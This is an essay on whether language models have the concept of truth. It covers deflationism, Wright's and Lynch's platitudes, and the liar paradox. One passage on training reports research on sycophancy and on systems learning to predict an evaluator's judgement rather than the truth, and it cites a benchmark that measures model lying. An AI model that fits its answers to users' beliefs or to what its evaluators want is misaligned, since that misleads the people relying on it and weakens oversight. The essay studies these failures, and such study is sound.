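# Do language models have the concept of truth, or only truthful outputs?

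## The word, the concept and the property of truth

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that takes in text and produces more of it. Much of what these programs produce is true, but that doesn't settle whether they have the concept of truth, that is, whether anything in them amounts to thinking *that* something is true. Even a much simpler machine can produce true outputs without having the concept.

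A talking clock plays a recording of the time when someone presses a button. A decent one can do this for years with hardly a false announcement, yet nobody thinks it has the concept of truth. If it runs ten minutes slow, it announces the wrong time in the same tone, and no part of the mechanism detects the error. Suppose the manufacturer adds a recording so that every announcement ends with "and that is true". The clock would then produce the word "true", nearly always in the right place, but it would be no closer to having the concept.

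Philosophers dispute whether a device like the clock asserts anything. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, report that on the standard view in epistemology (the theory of knowledge), only humans can testify. They also discuss a rival notion, "quasi-testimony", on which devices can do so under some conditions. The clock works as an example on either view.

### Water and H2O

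The extra recording gave the clock a truth predicate, meaning the words "is true" or their equivalent in another language. The concept of truth, by contrast, is what a thinker uses in thinking that something is true. The property of truth is what all true statements, beliefs or propositions have, whether or not anyone thinks of them as true. *In defence of the villain*, by the philosopher Jeremy Wyatt, gives an example of the concept and one of the property. Someone uses the concept when they think that nothing Bruno says about microbiology is true. If Larissa asserts that the average New Zealander would find Mount Taranaki hard to climb, and this is so, then what she asserts has the property.

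The usual way to distinguish the word, the concept and the property is an analogy with water, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth* traces to a 1996 book by the philosopher William Alston. The word appears in the predicate "is water". Anyone competent with the word has the concept of water as the clear, tasteless liquid that comes out of taps and runs in rivers. The property of being water turned out to be the property of being H2O. People had the concept for thousands of years before anyone knew the chemistry, so having a concept does not require knowing the nature of the property it picks out.

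Jamin Asay writes in *TRUTH: A Concept Unlike Any Other* that studying the concept of truth means studying part of how minds work, while studying the property means studying part of the world. A complete theory of the property would therefore not settle whether language models have the concept, much as we can't learn from chemistry whether a particular two-year-old has the concept of water.

The encyclopedia counts anyone who uses "true" competently as having the concept. But the clock with its extra recording shows that competent use has to involve more than producing the word at the right moments, though how much more is disputed.

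### What can be true

Philosophers disagree about whether the things that are true are sentences, utterances, beliefs or propositions. The sentence "It is four o'clock" is true at four and false at five, so the sentence by itself is neither true nor false. But someone who uses it on a given occasion says something that is true or false. This is roughly what philosophers mean by a proposition, the true or false thing that a declarative sentence says. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows most of the theorists it surveys in treating propositions as primary, so that a sentence or belief is true when it expresses a true proposition. The logician Alfred Tarski, whose work in the 1930s gave the subject its formal tools, preferred sentences, though mainly for convenience.

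Whichever candidate for truth-bearer one picks, it has to mean something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006, revised 2025), theories that otherwise agree on very little require a truth-bearer to make a claim about what the world is like before it can be true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that an output has a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it, and that language models cannot plausibly have them. If they are right, no model output is strictly true or false, although they grant that people can still acquire true beliefs from reading one. For now, "true output" can mean an output that expresses a true proposition as its readers understand the words, and even someone who accepts their argument can use the term this way.

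### Alston's constraint

Alston thought truth could have a hidden nature, as water did. In a 2002 passage that Asay quotes, he allows that the property may be some kind of correspondence with the facts, even though the ordinary concept of truth does not specify any such correspondence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a correspondence theory, the belief that the singer Samuel Ramey sings is true because the world contains a matching fact, made up of Ramey and his singing. A coherence theorist holds instead that a belief is true when it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs. A person can use "true" correctly all their life without having a view on which theory is right.

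The concept still has content. Alston argued in a presidential address that a statement is true or false because of the way things are, not because of the reasons or evidence anyone has for it. He took this to be part of the concept of truth.

Alston argued that the concept of truth limits what can count as the nature of truth, even though that nature may be hidden from us. Wyatt, in *Editorial Introduction to 'Truth: Concept Meets Property'*, formulates this as Alston's constraint. A theory is about the nature of a given property only if it entails that sufficiently many of the things we would ordinarily take to have the property do have it, and that sufficiently many of those we would ordinarily take to lack it do lack it. For example, to be about heat at all, an account must pick out whatever in hot objects produces sensations of heat. There is more room for correction with fish. A biologist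 may deny that whales are fish, although people have called them fish, but a biological account that excluded most of what people call fish would not be an account of fish.

Alston used the constraint to argue against epistemic theories of truth, which identify being true with being justified or verifiable. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of the claim that there is uranium in some region of the universe too distant for anyone to inspect before the universe ends. Most people would think the claim is either true or false, whether or not anyone could find out. Someone who equates truth with verifiability has no reason to say it is either. Alston held that such mismatches are extensive enough to show that epistemic theories are not theories of truth at all. How extensive they are depends on which propositions one counts, since nearly everything people say in everyday conversation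 can be checked.

Wyatt points out that "sufficiently many" doesn't specify a number. He imagines a correspondence theory that matches ordinary thought everywhere except in aesthetics, where it implies that none of the claims people ordinarily consider true are true. This could be a theory of truth with one surprising result or a theory of something slightly different, and he suspects that two philosophers who disagree about which it is might have to accept their disagreement.

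It is also not obvious how people ordinarily think about truth. Wyatt describes a questionnaire by Robert Barnard and Joseph Ulatowski in which non-philosophers tended to agree that a true claim would remain true even if no one had ever discovered it, and strongly disagreed that a claim is true if everyone agrees with it. They also tended to disagree that a true claim is true for everyone, while professional philosophers tended to agree, though Wyatt notes that the wording of this item may be ambiguous. Even so, people's answers do not clearly fit a single view of truth, which makes it harder to test a machine against "the ordinary concept".

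### Two disputes about deflationism

Deflationism is a family of views on which truth has no underlying nature to discover and the word "true" serves mainly to endorse and to generalise. Substantivists think there is more to truth. Wyatt, drawing on Alston, argues that this dispute, perhaps the largest in the theory of truth, is really two disputes, one about the concept of truth and one about the property. A philosopher can therefore be a deflationist about one and a substantivist about the other.

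A deflationist about the concept holds that we have it only because it lets us express things we otherwise couldn't. Without the concept of truth, someone who distrusts Bruno on microbiology would have to think that if he says that *p*, and *p* is about microbiology, then not-*p*; that if he says that *q*, and *q* is about microbiology, then not-*q*; and so on without end. No human could think all of that, but anyone with the concept can think that nothing Bruno says about microbiology is true. A deflationist about the property holds that if there is such a property, it explains nothing. On this view, "snow is white" is true because snow is white, and no further explanation is needed.

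Wyatt crosses the two disputes and names people in each position:

| | Substantive view of the property | Deflationary view of the property |
|---|---|---|
| **Substantive view of the concept** | William James, Gila Sher | Asay |
| **Deflationary view of the concept** | William Alston, arguably Crispin Wright | Paul Horwich |

Asay's combination of views is unusual. He thinks the concept of truth is useful for explaining things, for example in theories of linguistic meaning, but that truth is a property only in the minimal sense in which being either a bachelor or near a pangolin is a property. Wyatt says there are "at least" four combinations. Kevin Scharp, whom Wyatt groups with Horwich, holds that paradoxes such as the liar ("This sentence is not true") make the concept inconsistent and that no property corresponds to it. Scharp thinks we should replace it with two new concepts for theoretical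 work.

For language models, the rows of this table matter more than the columns. If Horwich is right, having the concept of truth goes together with being able to use the word "true", and a program might acquire it easily. If Asay is right, the concept is a component of every propositional thought, so a program has it only if it has such thoughts, however well it uses the word. The choice of column makes no comparable difference. On every theory in the table, the clock's announcements can be true even though the clock has no concept of truth.

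### How a language model comes by its answers

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which grew out of a conference of more than 100 researchers and officials, defines an AI model as a computer program, often created automatically by learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. A language model's input is text, and its immediate output is a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A very large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters, determines how the program computes these probabilities from the input. Developers set the parameters by running the program over an enormous body of text. At each point in the text, the training procedure takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the actual next token and calculates a penalty of −ln *p*. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.11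 for a probability of 0.9. The procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. To write, the trained model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

That penalty does not depend on whether a sentence is true. Where the training text reads "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the procedure favours "Sydney". A good predictor of text will often be a good source on capitals, but this is because people write enough accurate sentences about them. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) goes further, arguing that the outputs are statistical recombinations of the input texts, so truth is not a relevant criterion for them and cannot easily become one. This is a fair description of the penalty, but the trained program may still compute something related to truth, because a procedure that rewards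 prediction may favour any internal calculation that helps with predicting.

The account also leaves out later training, in which developers train the text-predictor further on examples of good answers and then on scores that human raters or automatic checks give its own answers. When the score depends on whether the answer is right, something like truth does affect training, though only as the evaluator judges it. Suppose a human engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, every label in training is accurate, and a system learns to give the same labels. It may have learned to predict which code is correct, or it may have learned to predict what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to spot, and training contained none. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves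 that a training method which looks only at behaviour, and has no preference among equally capable systems, may produce a system that predicts the evaluator's judgement even if the feedback was perfect throughout. It also proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes that a system can learn, every fully capable system will copy the evaluator. These theorems concern idealised agents that respond optimally to any change in their surroundings, so they show what training fails to guarantee, not what any existing model has learned. A related but cruder problem is familiar in practice. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) describes sycophancy, the tendency of models to fit an answer to the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth.

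A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, then computes new lists from the earlier ones, layer after layer, until it outputs probabilities. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Unlike the parameters, which are fixed once training ends, the activations are different for every text the model processes. Researchers with access to the model can record them and look for differences between true sentences and false ones, which they would not find inside the talking clock. For instance, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, used activations from 16 models to sort statements as true, false or neither.

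### True, truthful and honest

"True", "truthful" and "honest" overlap in everyday speech but have separate meanings here. "True" applies to what an output says. An output is truthful if it asserts nothing false, whatever produced it. It is honest if it matches what the system represents as true, assuming the system represents anything as true. The clock's four o'clock announcement is truthful but neither honest nor dishonest, because the clock doesn't represent anything as true.

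Friedl and colleagues define the difference between truthful and honest answers using an imaginary weather reporter, a system that receives readings of temperature, rainfall and wind and must say whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured. If *Y* stands for whether the sun was shining, the answer *y* is truthful if and only if *Y* = *y*. It is honest if and only if no other value of *Y* is more probable, given the readings, under the system's own model of the weather. If that model makes sunshine 70 per cent likely but the sky was in fact overcast, "sunny" is honest but untruthful. If the system instead answered "overcast" because the user hoped to hear it, the answer would be truthful but dishonest.

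Under this definition, a system that gives 40 per cent probability to sun, 35 to cloud and 25 to fog is honest if it answers "sunny" without qualification, though a person who said it with that much doubt might not seem honest. Other writers count admitting doubt as part of honesty. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) finds no agreed definition of honesty for AI systems: some work equates it with accuracy, and more recent work requires a model to answer what it knows and admit what it does not.

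*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, separates honesty from accuracy. Honesty is measured by whether the model's statement matches its belief, and accuracy by whether that belief matches the facts. The test credits a model with a belief only if the model holds to it consistently. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also send a traveller to Paris when asked the way to the French capital. Both measures presuppose that the model has a belief. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concedes that researchers sometimes cannot tell what, if anything, a model takes to be true, and that honesty is then "operationally undefined".

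Honesty therefore requires more than truthfulness, because the words must match an inner state. But it may not require the concept of truth. A system could represent rain, and report rain because it does so, without representing anything as *true*. Similarly, a small child can believe that it is raining before she can think that what her brother said about the rain is true. Asay would object that the child's belief already involves the concept of truth. Anyone who disagrees with him needs more than honest reports to show that a system has the concept.

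Whether a model has the concept of truth depends on what belongs to the concept and on what a thinker must be able to do with it. Philosophers often try to capture what belongs to it in platitudes, which are principles about truth that anyone who understands the word should accept. True outputs don't show that a model has the concept, because the clock produces them too. Neither does using the word "true" in the right places, because the clock with the extra recording also does that. The remaining question is which other facts about a model would show that it has the concept.

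## What the minimalist platitudes say about truth

Most philosophers accept the equivalence schema, whatever else they believe about truth. The schema is the pattern "it is true that *p* if and only if *p*", where both *p*s stand for the same declarative sentence: it is true that penguins waddle if and only if penguins waddle. Paul Horwich thinks that such instances are the whole theory of truth, even though we seem to learn little about truth from them. Crispin Wright thinks that anyone who accepts them has already conceded more than deflationism allows. Both views are called minimalism, so the term is ambiguous unless it is clear whose view is meant.

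### What "true" adds

The word "true" seems redundant in an instance of the schema. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997, revised 2026) quotes Frank Ramsey, who held in the 1920s that "it is true that Caesar was murdered" means the same as "Caesar was murdered."

One can accept the schema without going that far. In *The Elusive Nature of Truth*, Lynch (2000) sorts equivalences by how closely their two halves are connected. "John is a bachelor" and "John is an unmarried adult male" have the same meaning. "This object has a shape" and "this object has a size" differ in meaning, but nobody could understand one without some grasp of the other. "An omniscient being knows that snow is white" is equivalent to "snow is white", but a person can understand the second without any idea of omniscience. Deflationists usually think the two halves of the schema have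 the same meaning, as in the bachelor example. Alston compares the schema to the omniscience example, because he thinks someone could grasp that grass is green and lack the concept of truth. Lynch prefers the comparison with shape and size. Their disagreement bears on what a thinker needs in order to have the concept, which the next section discusses.

The word "true" is useful when a speaker endorses a claim without stating it. A person who has forgotten what Fermat's Last Theorem is can still assert that Fermat's Last Theorem is true. Philosophers call this blind endorsement. We can't delete "is true" here, because that would leave only a name instead of a sentence.

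"Everything she said is true" is a general endorsement. Like the thought that nothing Bruno says about microbiology is true, it covers any number of claims at once. It needs the word "true" for a grammatical reason. A logician can write the claim as "for every *p*, if she said that *p*, then *p*", but ordinary English has no good equivalent. The pronoun "it" can stand in for a noun but not for a whole sentence, so "if she said it, then it" is not English. Adding "is true" makes it grammatical, as in "if she said it, then it is true". The schema guarantees that this addition is harmless, because for each thing she said, calling it true comes to the same as saying it.

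The concept of truth also lets a listener move from a general belief about what someone said to a belief about the world. A listener who accepts that everything a speaker said is true, and then learns that she said the bridge is closed, can conclude that it is true that the bridge is closed. The listener needs the schema to get from there to the belief that the bridge is closed, which is their reason to take another road.

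### Horwich's minimalism and Wright's

Horwich takes the instances of the schema as axioms, one for every proposition except those that lead to paradox. He thinks these axioms account for both the concept and the property of truth, and that truth has no more basic definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he accepts that truth is a property, but only a "logical" one with no underlying nature, and he thinks we have the concept only because we need it to generalise.

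Horwich's list of axioms is infinite, but some general claims about truth cannot be proved from it. One is the claim that every proposition of the form "if *p*, then *p*" is true, which anyone who understands "true" and "if" ought to accept. We can prove each instance from the axioms, such as that it is true that if it is raining then it is raining. But a proof has finitely many steps, so it can use only finitely many axioms, and no finite set of them yields a conclusion about every proposition. Philosophers call this the generalisation problem. Horwich answers that when we see how the proof goes in one case, we see that it would go the same way in any other, and that this justifies the general claim. Several critics reject this answer. It seems right to me as an account of how people actually reach such conclusions, but it relies on an ability to generalise that the axioms do not provide.

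Wright's minimalism starts from a longer list of platitudes. In *Truth: A Traditional Debate Reviewed* (1998), Crispin Wright doubts that anyone will define truth in other terms, and he borrows an example from Alvin Plantinga to show how such a definition can fail. Suppose "true" means "would be believed by ideal thinkers in ideal conditions". It is true that actual conditions are not ideal, but ideal thinkers in ideal conditions would not believe this, so the definition makes it untrue.

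Crispin Wright therefore gives up on defining truth and instead collects platitudes that connect it with concepts such as assertion, belief and evidence. On his view, any predicate that satisfies these platitudes is a truth predicate. Cory Wright (2005), in *On the Functionalization of Pluralist Approaches to Truth*, quotes him as saying that a predicate with certain "very general features" qualifies "just on that account".

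The platitudes leave room for truth to consist in different things in different subjects. The truth of a claim about a coffee cup presumably depends on the cup. In arithmetic, truth might consist in following from the axioms. Wright's other candidate is "superassertibility". A statement is superassertible if someone could find a justification for it that would survive no matter how much more anyone learned. He argues that this property satisfies all his platitudes in subjects where every truth is knowable and the evidence never disappears. Moral principles may meet those conditions, but the distant past probably doesn't. He later describes the position in *A Plurality of Pluralisms* as one concept with many properties, and adds that a property must satisfy everything on the finished list to count as truth. The concept of a game is looser, since an activity can be a game with only some of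 the typical features.

### The list

Wright proposes seven platitudes in the 1998 paper. The examples here are new.

- **Transparency.** To assert something is to present it as true, and any attitude to a proposition is an attitude to its truth. Someone who fears that the ferry has sunk fears that it is true that the ferry has sunk.
- **Opacity.** Some truths may be beyond a given thinker, and perhaps beyond everyone. Some exact number of people crossed London Bridge on 3 May 1700, and probably nobody will ever know it.
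- **Embedding.** If a claim can be true or false, so can its negation and its combinations with other such claims. "The soup is salty" can be true, and so can "the soup isn't salty" and "the soup is salty or the cook forgot".
- **Correspondence.** A true proposition fits how things are. "The door is locked" is true if the door is the way the speaker describes it.
- **Contrast.** A proposition can be true without being justified, and justified without being true. A wild guess at a lottery number may be right, and a careful doctor's diagnosis may be wrong.
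- **Timelessness.** What is true once is always true, given suitable changes of tense. If "it is raining" is true on Monday, "it was raining yesterday" is true on Tuesday.
- **Absoluteness.** Truth has no degrees. If a train left at 9.02, "it left at 9.01" is closer to the truth than "it left at ten", but both are false.

Wright admits that some of these platitudes are controversial and doesn't claim the list is complete. In *A Plurality of Pluralisms* he describes the method as proposing principles, looking for counterexamples and revising them.

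The seven platitudes are not independent. Transparency amounts to the schema. Correspondence follows from the schema once we grant that "things are as the proposition that *p* has them" is equivalent to *p*. This makes the Correspondence platitude much weaker than the correspondence theory of truth, which requires a real relation between propositions and facts. Wright compares this to swapping "she did it for John" for "she did it on John's behalf", which we can do without deciding whether altruism is a relation between three things. Contrast also follows from the schema, with the help of Embedding and some elementary logic, and Wright's argument against deflationism depends on that derivation.

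*Conceptual engineering for truth* (Scharp, 2020) reproduces a list of six platitudes from a 2009 book by Michael Lynch. Two are versions of the schema, one for beliefs and one for propositions. "Objectivity", on which a belief is true if and only if things are as the believer takes them to be, is close to Correspondence, and "Warrant Independence" is the same principle as Contrast. The last two have no counterpart among Wright's seven. "Norm of Belief" is the principle that it is prima facie correct to believe a proposition if and only if it is true. "End of Inquiry" is the principle that true beliefs are, other things being equal, a worthy goal of inquiry. Lynch omits Embedding, Opacity, Timelessness and Absoluteness.

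The two additions matter because they connect truth with what thinkers ought to do. A community could apply a word to all and only the true propositions but attach no importance to it, much as we might sort propositions by whether they mention an animal. It is at least doubtful that their word would mean "true".

### An unseen coin

Wright does not need Lynch's additions to connect truth with a standard, because he thinks the schema already contains one. Suppose someone tosses a coin in a dark room. It comes to rest flat on the floor, and nobody has looked at it. Let *p* be the proposition that the coin landed heads. The derivation has four lines:

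1. It is true that *p* if and only if *p*. (This is the schema.)
2. It is not true that *p* if and only if not-*p*. (Negate both sides of line 1.)
3. It is true that not-*p* if and only if not-*p*. (This is the schema again, with not-*p* in place of *p*.)
4. It is not true that *p* exactly when it is true that not-*p*. (Lines 2 and 3 have the same right-hand side, so their left-hand sides are equivalent.)

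We would expect line 4 to hold for the coin. If it is not true that the coin landed heads, then it is true that the coin did not land heads.

A proposition is warranted when the available evidence justifies accepting it. If we replace "true" with "warranted", line 4 becomes "it is not warranted that the coin landed heads if and only if it is warranted that it did not". The left-hand side holds because nobody has any reason to think the coin landed heads, but the right-hand side fails because nobody has any reason to think it landed tails either. So "true" and "warranted" behave differently wherever the evidence is neutral, and anyone who accepts the schema and the ordinary logic of "not" must accept the difference. A later section describes a method for probing language models that also uses the way truth interacts with negation.

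Wright uses this against deflationism. Deflationists typically describe "true" as a device for endorsing propositions, but to endorse something is to commend it as meeting some standard. When a parent points at the pistachio ice cream and calls it a nice one, the standard is roughly how good it tastes. Deflationists can't say that the standard for calling a proposition true is truth itself, since a special standard that only "true" marks would look very much like a substantial property. The only other candidate seems to be warrant. But then "not true" should mean that the proposition falls short of warrant, and the coin example shows that it doesn't. The schema, which deflationists put at the centre of their theory, is therefore incompatible with their account of what the word is for.

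Wright concludes that accepting a proposition can go wrong in two separate ways. Someone who believes without evidence that a coin landed heads is open to criticism however it landed. If it landed tails, they have also made a second kind of mistake, which they would have made even if a normally reliable witness had told them it landed heads.

The derivation is open to dispute for borderline claims, such as that a middling pile of sand is a heap. Some philosophers hold that such claims are neither true nor false. On their view, it is not true that the pile is a heap and not true that it isn't one, which contradicts line 4. Others hold that there is a truth of the matter which we can't know. Competent speakers hold both views, so rejecting line 4 for heaps does not show that someone lacks the concept of truth, though rejecting it for the coin would be much stranger.

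### Can the deflationist answer?

Ian Rumfitt replied in 1995 that deflationists can appeal to more than Wright had allowed them. Besides warrants for asserting things, there are warrants for denying them, which Rumfitt calls anti-warrants. To deny that a coin landed heads is to assert that it did not, so an anti-warrant for heads is also a warrant for not-heads. If "true" signals a warrant and "not true" signals an anti-warrant, the deflationist can therefore infer "it is true that not-*p*" from "it is not true that *p*". Until someone looks at the coin, there is neither a warrant nor an anti-warrant for heads, and the argument from neutral evidence no longer seems to work.

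Wright answers by negating both sides of line 4, which gives "it is not the case that it is not true that *p* if and only if it is not true that not-*p*". On Rumfitt's reading, this becomes "there is no anti-warrant for *p* if and only if there is an anti-warrant for not-*p*". In the coin case, there is no anti-warrant for heads, but there is none for not-heads either, so this equivalence also fails.

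This works if the added "not" means that there is no anti-warrant. Rumfitt could insist that "not" always expresses denial, even when one "not" is applied to another. He would then need another way to describe the coin, since we would naturally say that we do *not* have grounds to deny either result. As it stands, the exchange favours Wright.

Horwich's reply is better, and Hartry Field gives much the same one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, both agree that we use "true" to express a standard beyond warrant, but deny that this makes truth a substantial property. Anyone who asserts that snow is green when snow is not green has made a faulty assertion, even if their evidence was good. We can state that standard, and the corresponding one for the coin or anything else, without the word "true". We need the word only to state all these standards at once, by saying that an assertion is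 faulty if what it asserts is not true. Deflationists already held that we use the word to generalise in this way.

Wright also shows that truth can be a single property even though the facts that make different propositions true, such as snow's being white and penguins' waddling, seem to have nothing in common. Many legitimate properties vary in this way. For one parent, being twice as old as one's eldest child means being twice as old as Geoffrey, and for another it means being twice as old as Gwen. It is still one property, and we can say in general what it takes to have it. Wright's argument doesn't establish that the property of truth explains anything, and Horwich denies that it does.

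The dispute about the property of truth is therefore still open, but Wright and Horwich are closer on the concept than their labels suggest. Both expect a person who has the concept to distinguish whether the coin landed heads from whether anyone has reason to think it did. Someone who never drew that distinction, and called a claim "true" whenever the evidence supported it and "not true" whenever it did not, would be using "true" to mean "warranted".

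### What it takes to be capable of truth

Some sentences, such as "Shut the door", are neither true nor false. Wright sets a low bar for being capable of truth. The sentences of a discourse (a region of talk such as ethics or chemistry) meet it if they combine with "not", "if", "and" and "or" in the ordinary way, if they fit into reports of what people believe, doubt or hope, and if speakers recognise standards for when affirming them is warranted.

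"That joke is funny" passes the minimalist test for whether a sentence can be true or false. We can say that if the joke is funny, Ben should tell it at the wedding, or that Mia doubts it is funny, and we recognise better and worse grounds for an opinion about whether it is. Moral, aesthetic and legal claims pass too. "Shut the door" fails, because "if shut the door, then..." is not a sentence.

Wright thinks the bar can be this low because introducing a truth predicate takes so little. Given any sentences that meet the conditions, we can stipulate that a new predicate applies to the proposition that *p* if and only if *p*. This schema gives us Transparency, Correspondence, Contrast and a modest degree of Opacity. We get Embedding by extending the stipulation to negations and other combinations, and Timelessness by adding the usual links between tenses. Absoluteness holds unless we also define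 "truer".

This is a problem for expressivists in ethics, who hold that "stealing is wrong" expresses an attitude such as disapproval and only looks like a statement that could be true. Frank Jackson, Graham Oppy and Michael Smith objected in 1994 that Wright had left out the platitude that to assert something is to express a belief. Many philosophers, following Hume, think that a belief cannot by itself move anyone to act. If moral claims express states that can by themselves move people to act, then they do not express beliefs, and so they are not assertions of anything true or false, even though they fit grammatically after "if".

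Wright replies that philosophers still argue about whether beliefs can motivate and whether moral attitudes do, so a principle that settles the question against moral truth is not a platitude. He suggests that the real platitude uses Simon Blackburn's broader notion of a "commitment", which is anything that people express in declarative sentences, argue about, doubt and reason from. This reply successfully defends the low bar, but it also means that passing the bar reveals very little about the speaker's state of mind.

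We learn even less from it about machines, because Wright's conditions apply to a discourse, not to individual speakers. "It is four o'clock" belongs to a discourse that easily meets them, since English speakers negate the sentence, doubt it and check it against their watches. The talking clock does none of this. Its announcements can be true or false only because its listeners take them as English, and the same could be said of a language model's output unless there is some reason to credit the model with more.

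### The liar

Scharp argues that nothing could satisfy the platitudes, because they contradict one another. The simplest case is the liar paradox. Let L be the sentence "L is not true".

1. Suppose that L is true.
2. L is the sentence "L is not true", so "L is not true" is true.
3. By the schema, L is not true.
4. That contradicts the supposition, so L is not true.
5. By the schema again, "L is not true" is true.
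6. But that sentence is L, so L is true. L is both true and not true.

Every step seems valid, and the only principle about truth used is the schema, applied here to sentences. Blaming the word "not" doesn't help much, because the sentence "If this sentence is true, then 0 = 1" leads by similar reasoning to the conclusion that 0 = 1, and a variant of it can be used to prove any claim.

Scharp thinks the liar is only one of many paradoxes about truth. He sets aside platitudes that involve belief or inquiry, which are hard to state exactly, and concentrates on those that connect truth with logical words. In 1987 the logicians Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard took twelve such principles and worked out which combinations are consistent, given some background assumptions about logic and arithmetic. One of the twelve is that if *p*, then *p* is true; another is that a sentence and its negation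 are never both true. Scharp counts 27 distinct paradoxes among the twelve. For exactly nine of the consistent combinations, adding any other principle from the list would produce a contradiction.

Some weaker principles are consistent together. One lets us move from a proof of *p* to a proof that *p* is true, and another allows the reverse. They avoid the liar paradox because they apply only to what has been proved, while the liar argument applies the schema to a supposition at step 3. But they are too weak to recover everyday reasoning with "true", which constantly involves suppositions, as when we suppose that what the witness said is true and infer that the car was red.

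Scharp concludes from these results that no property corresponds to the concept of truth, but he does not deny that people have the concept.

Others give up something else. Horwich restricts the schema so that paradoxical instances are no longer axioms. Field gives up the logical law that every proposition either holds or does not. Dialetheists accept that the liar sentence is both true and not true. None of these responses is obviously wrong, but each rejects something that ordinary speakers would accept. Scharp's argument raises the most difficulty for Wright, who requires a truth property to satisfy every platitude on the finished list. Wright's method allows him to revise the list, but then the schema has exceptions and is no longer quite the platitude he started from.

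A test for having the concept of truth can't require someone to conform to every platitude in every case without ever falling into contradiction, because nobody who reasons in the usual way would pass, including Tarski. Scharp's standard is weaker: when a person rejects a platitude in conversation, that is *some* reason to think that their word "true" does not express the concept of truth, but other considerations can outweigh it. A logician who restricts the schema because of the liar paradox obviously still has the concept, but rejecting it for ordinary sentences about penguins would be stronger evidence that someone lacks it.

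The platitudes still provide a test if self-referential sentences are excluded. Almost nothing that people call true in a day involves self-reference, and the platitudes give clear and consistent verdicts on claims that don't involve it.

### What to look for in a speaker

The platitudes are about propositions, so to use them as a test, we have to ask what a speaker who respected them would do. The evidence has to come from how the speaker handles particular cases, preferably many of them. Agreeing with the platitudes when asked is not enough, because even a talking clock could play a recording that says a claim may be true without being justified.

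Defining truth by a list of platitudes may also be circular, an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on pluralist theories of truth attributes to Cory Wright. Whoever writes the list has to decide which platitudes are true, and so must already know what truth is. This may be a problem for someone who wants a definition, but it need not be one for an examiner who already has the concept and wants to find out whether somebody else does.

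The table restates the platitudes as such dispositions, for any speaker, human or not. The negation row comes from line 4 of Wright's derivation, and the last two rows come from Lynch. The table doesn't show whether having all of these dispositions is enough to have the concept of truth, or how language models perform when researchers test them.

| Platitude | Disposition | Example |
|---|---|---|
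| Transparency, or the equivalence schema | Moves freely between *p* and "it is true that *p*", including when the endorsement is blind or general | Told that everything Ana said is true, and that Ana said the coin landed heads, expects to find heads |
| Negation | Treats "it is not true that *p*" and "it is true that not-*p*" alike, outside borderline and paradoxical cases | Will not deny that "heads" is true and also deny that "not heads" is true |
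| Embedding | Uses a claim inside a longer one without asserting it | Says "if it landed heads, Ben pays" while having no view on how it landed |
| Correspondence | Settles whether a claim is true by checking what the claim is about | Asked whether Ben's "heads" is true, looks at the coin and ignores how confident Ben sounds |
| Contrast | Keeps "true" apart from "justified" in both directions | Says that Ben's blind guess was true, though he had no reason for it |
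| Opacity | Allows that a truth may be out of reach | When the coin falls down a drain unseen, still holds that it landed one way or the other |
| Timelessness | Changes the tense to keep hold of the same truth | After someone turns the coin over, replaces "it is showing heads" with "it was showing heads" |
| Absoluteness | Distinguishes being nearly right from being true | If 52 of 100 tosses were heads, calls "51" closer than "90" and calls both false |
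| Norm of Belief | Gives up a belief on finding that it is not true, however good the evidence for it was | Drops "heads" on seeing tails, although a reliable witness had reported heads |
| End of Inquiry | Prefers finding out to merely having an answer, other things being equal | Wants someone to look at the coin before Ben pays |

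## What it takes to have the concept of truth

Few people show all the dispositions in that table all of the time. People in a quarrel easily forget that a claim can be true without anyone having good reason to believe it, and a three-year-old may never have endorsed a claim blindly. Philosophers who accept the same platitudes can therefore disagree about how much of this the concept of truth requires. Horwich requires the right use of a word, and Asay an ability that a thinker could have without any words. For Donald Davidson, Michael Dummett and Huw Price, what matters is how a thinker regards being wrong.

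### Sorting true statements from false ones

Suppose Nora receives a box of cards with a statement on each. She puts nearly all the true ones in the left tray and nearly all the false ones in the right. Her having the concept of truth is only one possible explanation. The true cards may be printed in darker ink, and she may be sorting by that. Or she may look every statement up in an encyclopedia, and the left tray may mean no more to her than "in the encyclopedia". We could test that explanation by giving her statements that the encyclopedia gets wrong, but this would leave other explanations open.

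A thinker can also have the concept of truth and still be bad at sorting true statements from false ones. A medieval astronomer would have put "The sun goes round the Earth" with the true statements. He was wrong, but he had the concept of truth and used it when he thought the statement true.

Asay explains why the skill and the concept are distinct. We use the concept of a duck to sort animals, and we do it by inspecting the animals. But to find out whether "Donald is a duck" is true, we inspect Donald rather than the statement, and once we know he is a duck, we have no sorting left to do with the concept of truth. (Tautologies and contradictions are exceptions, because we can judge them from the statement alone.) True statements don't look alike, either. "The world population is over 7 billion" is much more similar to the false "The world population is under 7 billion" than to "2 is the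 only even prime number". So we can't recognise truths by comparing them with a typical truth, as some psychologists think we recognise birds by comparing them with a typical bird.

If Nora isn't relying on the ink, her success is mostly evidence of what she knows about populations, prime numbers and ducks.

### Accepting the schema

Horwich's condition is the easiest to test. In passages that Asay quotes, Horwich identifies the concept of truth with what people express by "true" when they understand the word. He says that understanding it consists in being disposed to accept the instances of the equivalence schema that one can formulate. Wyatt, in *Is TRUTH primitive?*, adds that one must accept them without any supporting argument. For example, someone with the concept needs no information about eels to accept that the proposition that eels migrate is true if and only if eels migrate.

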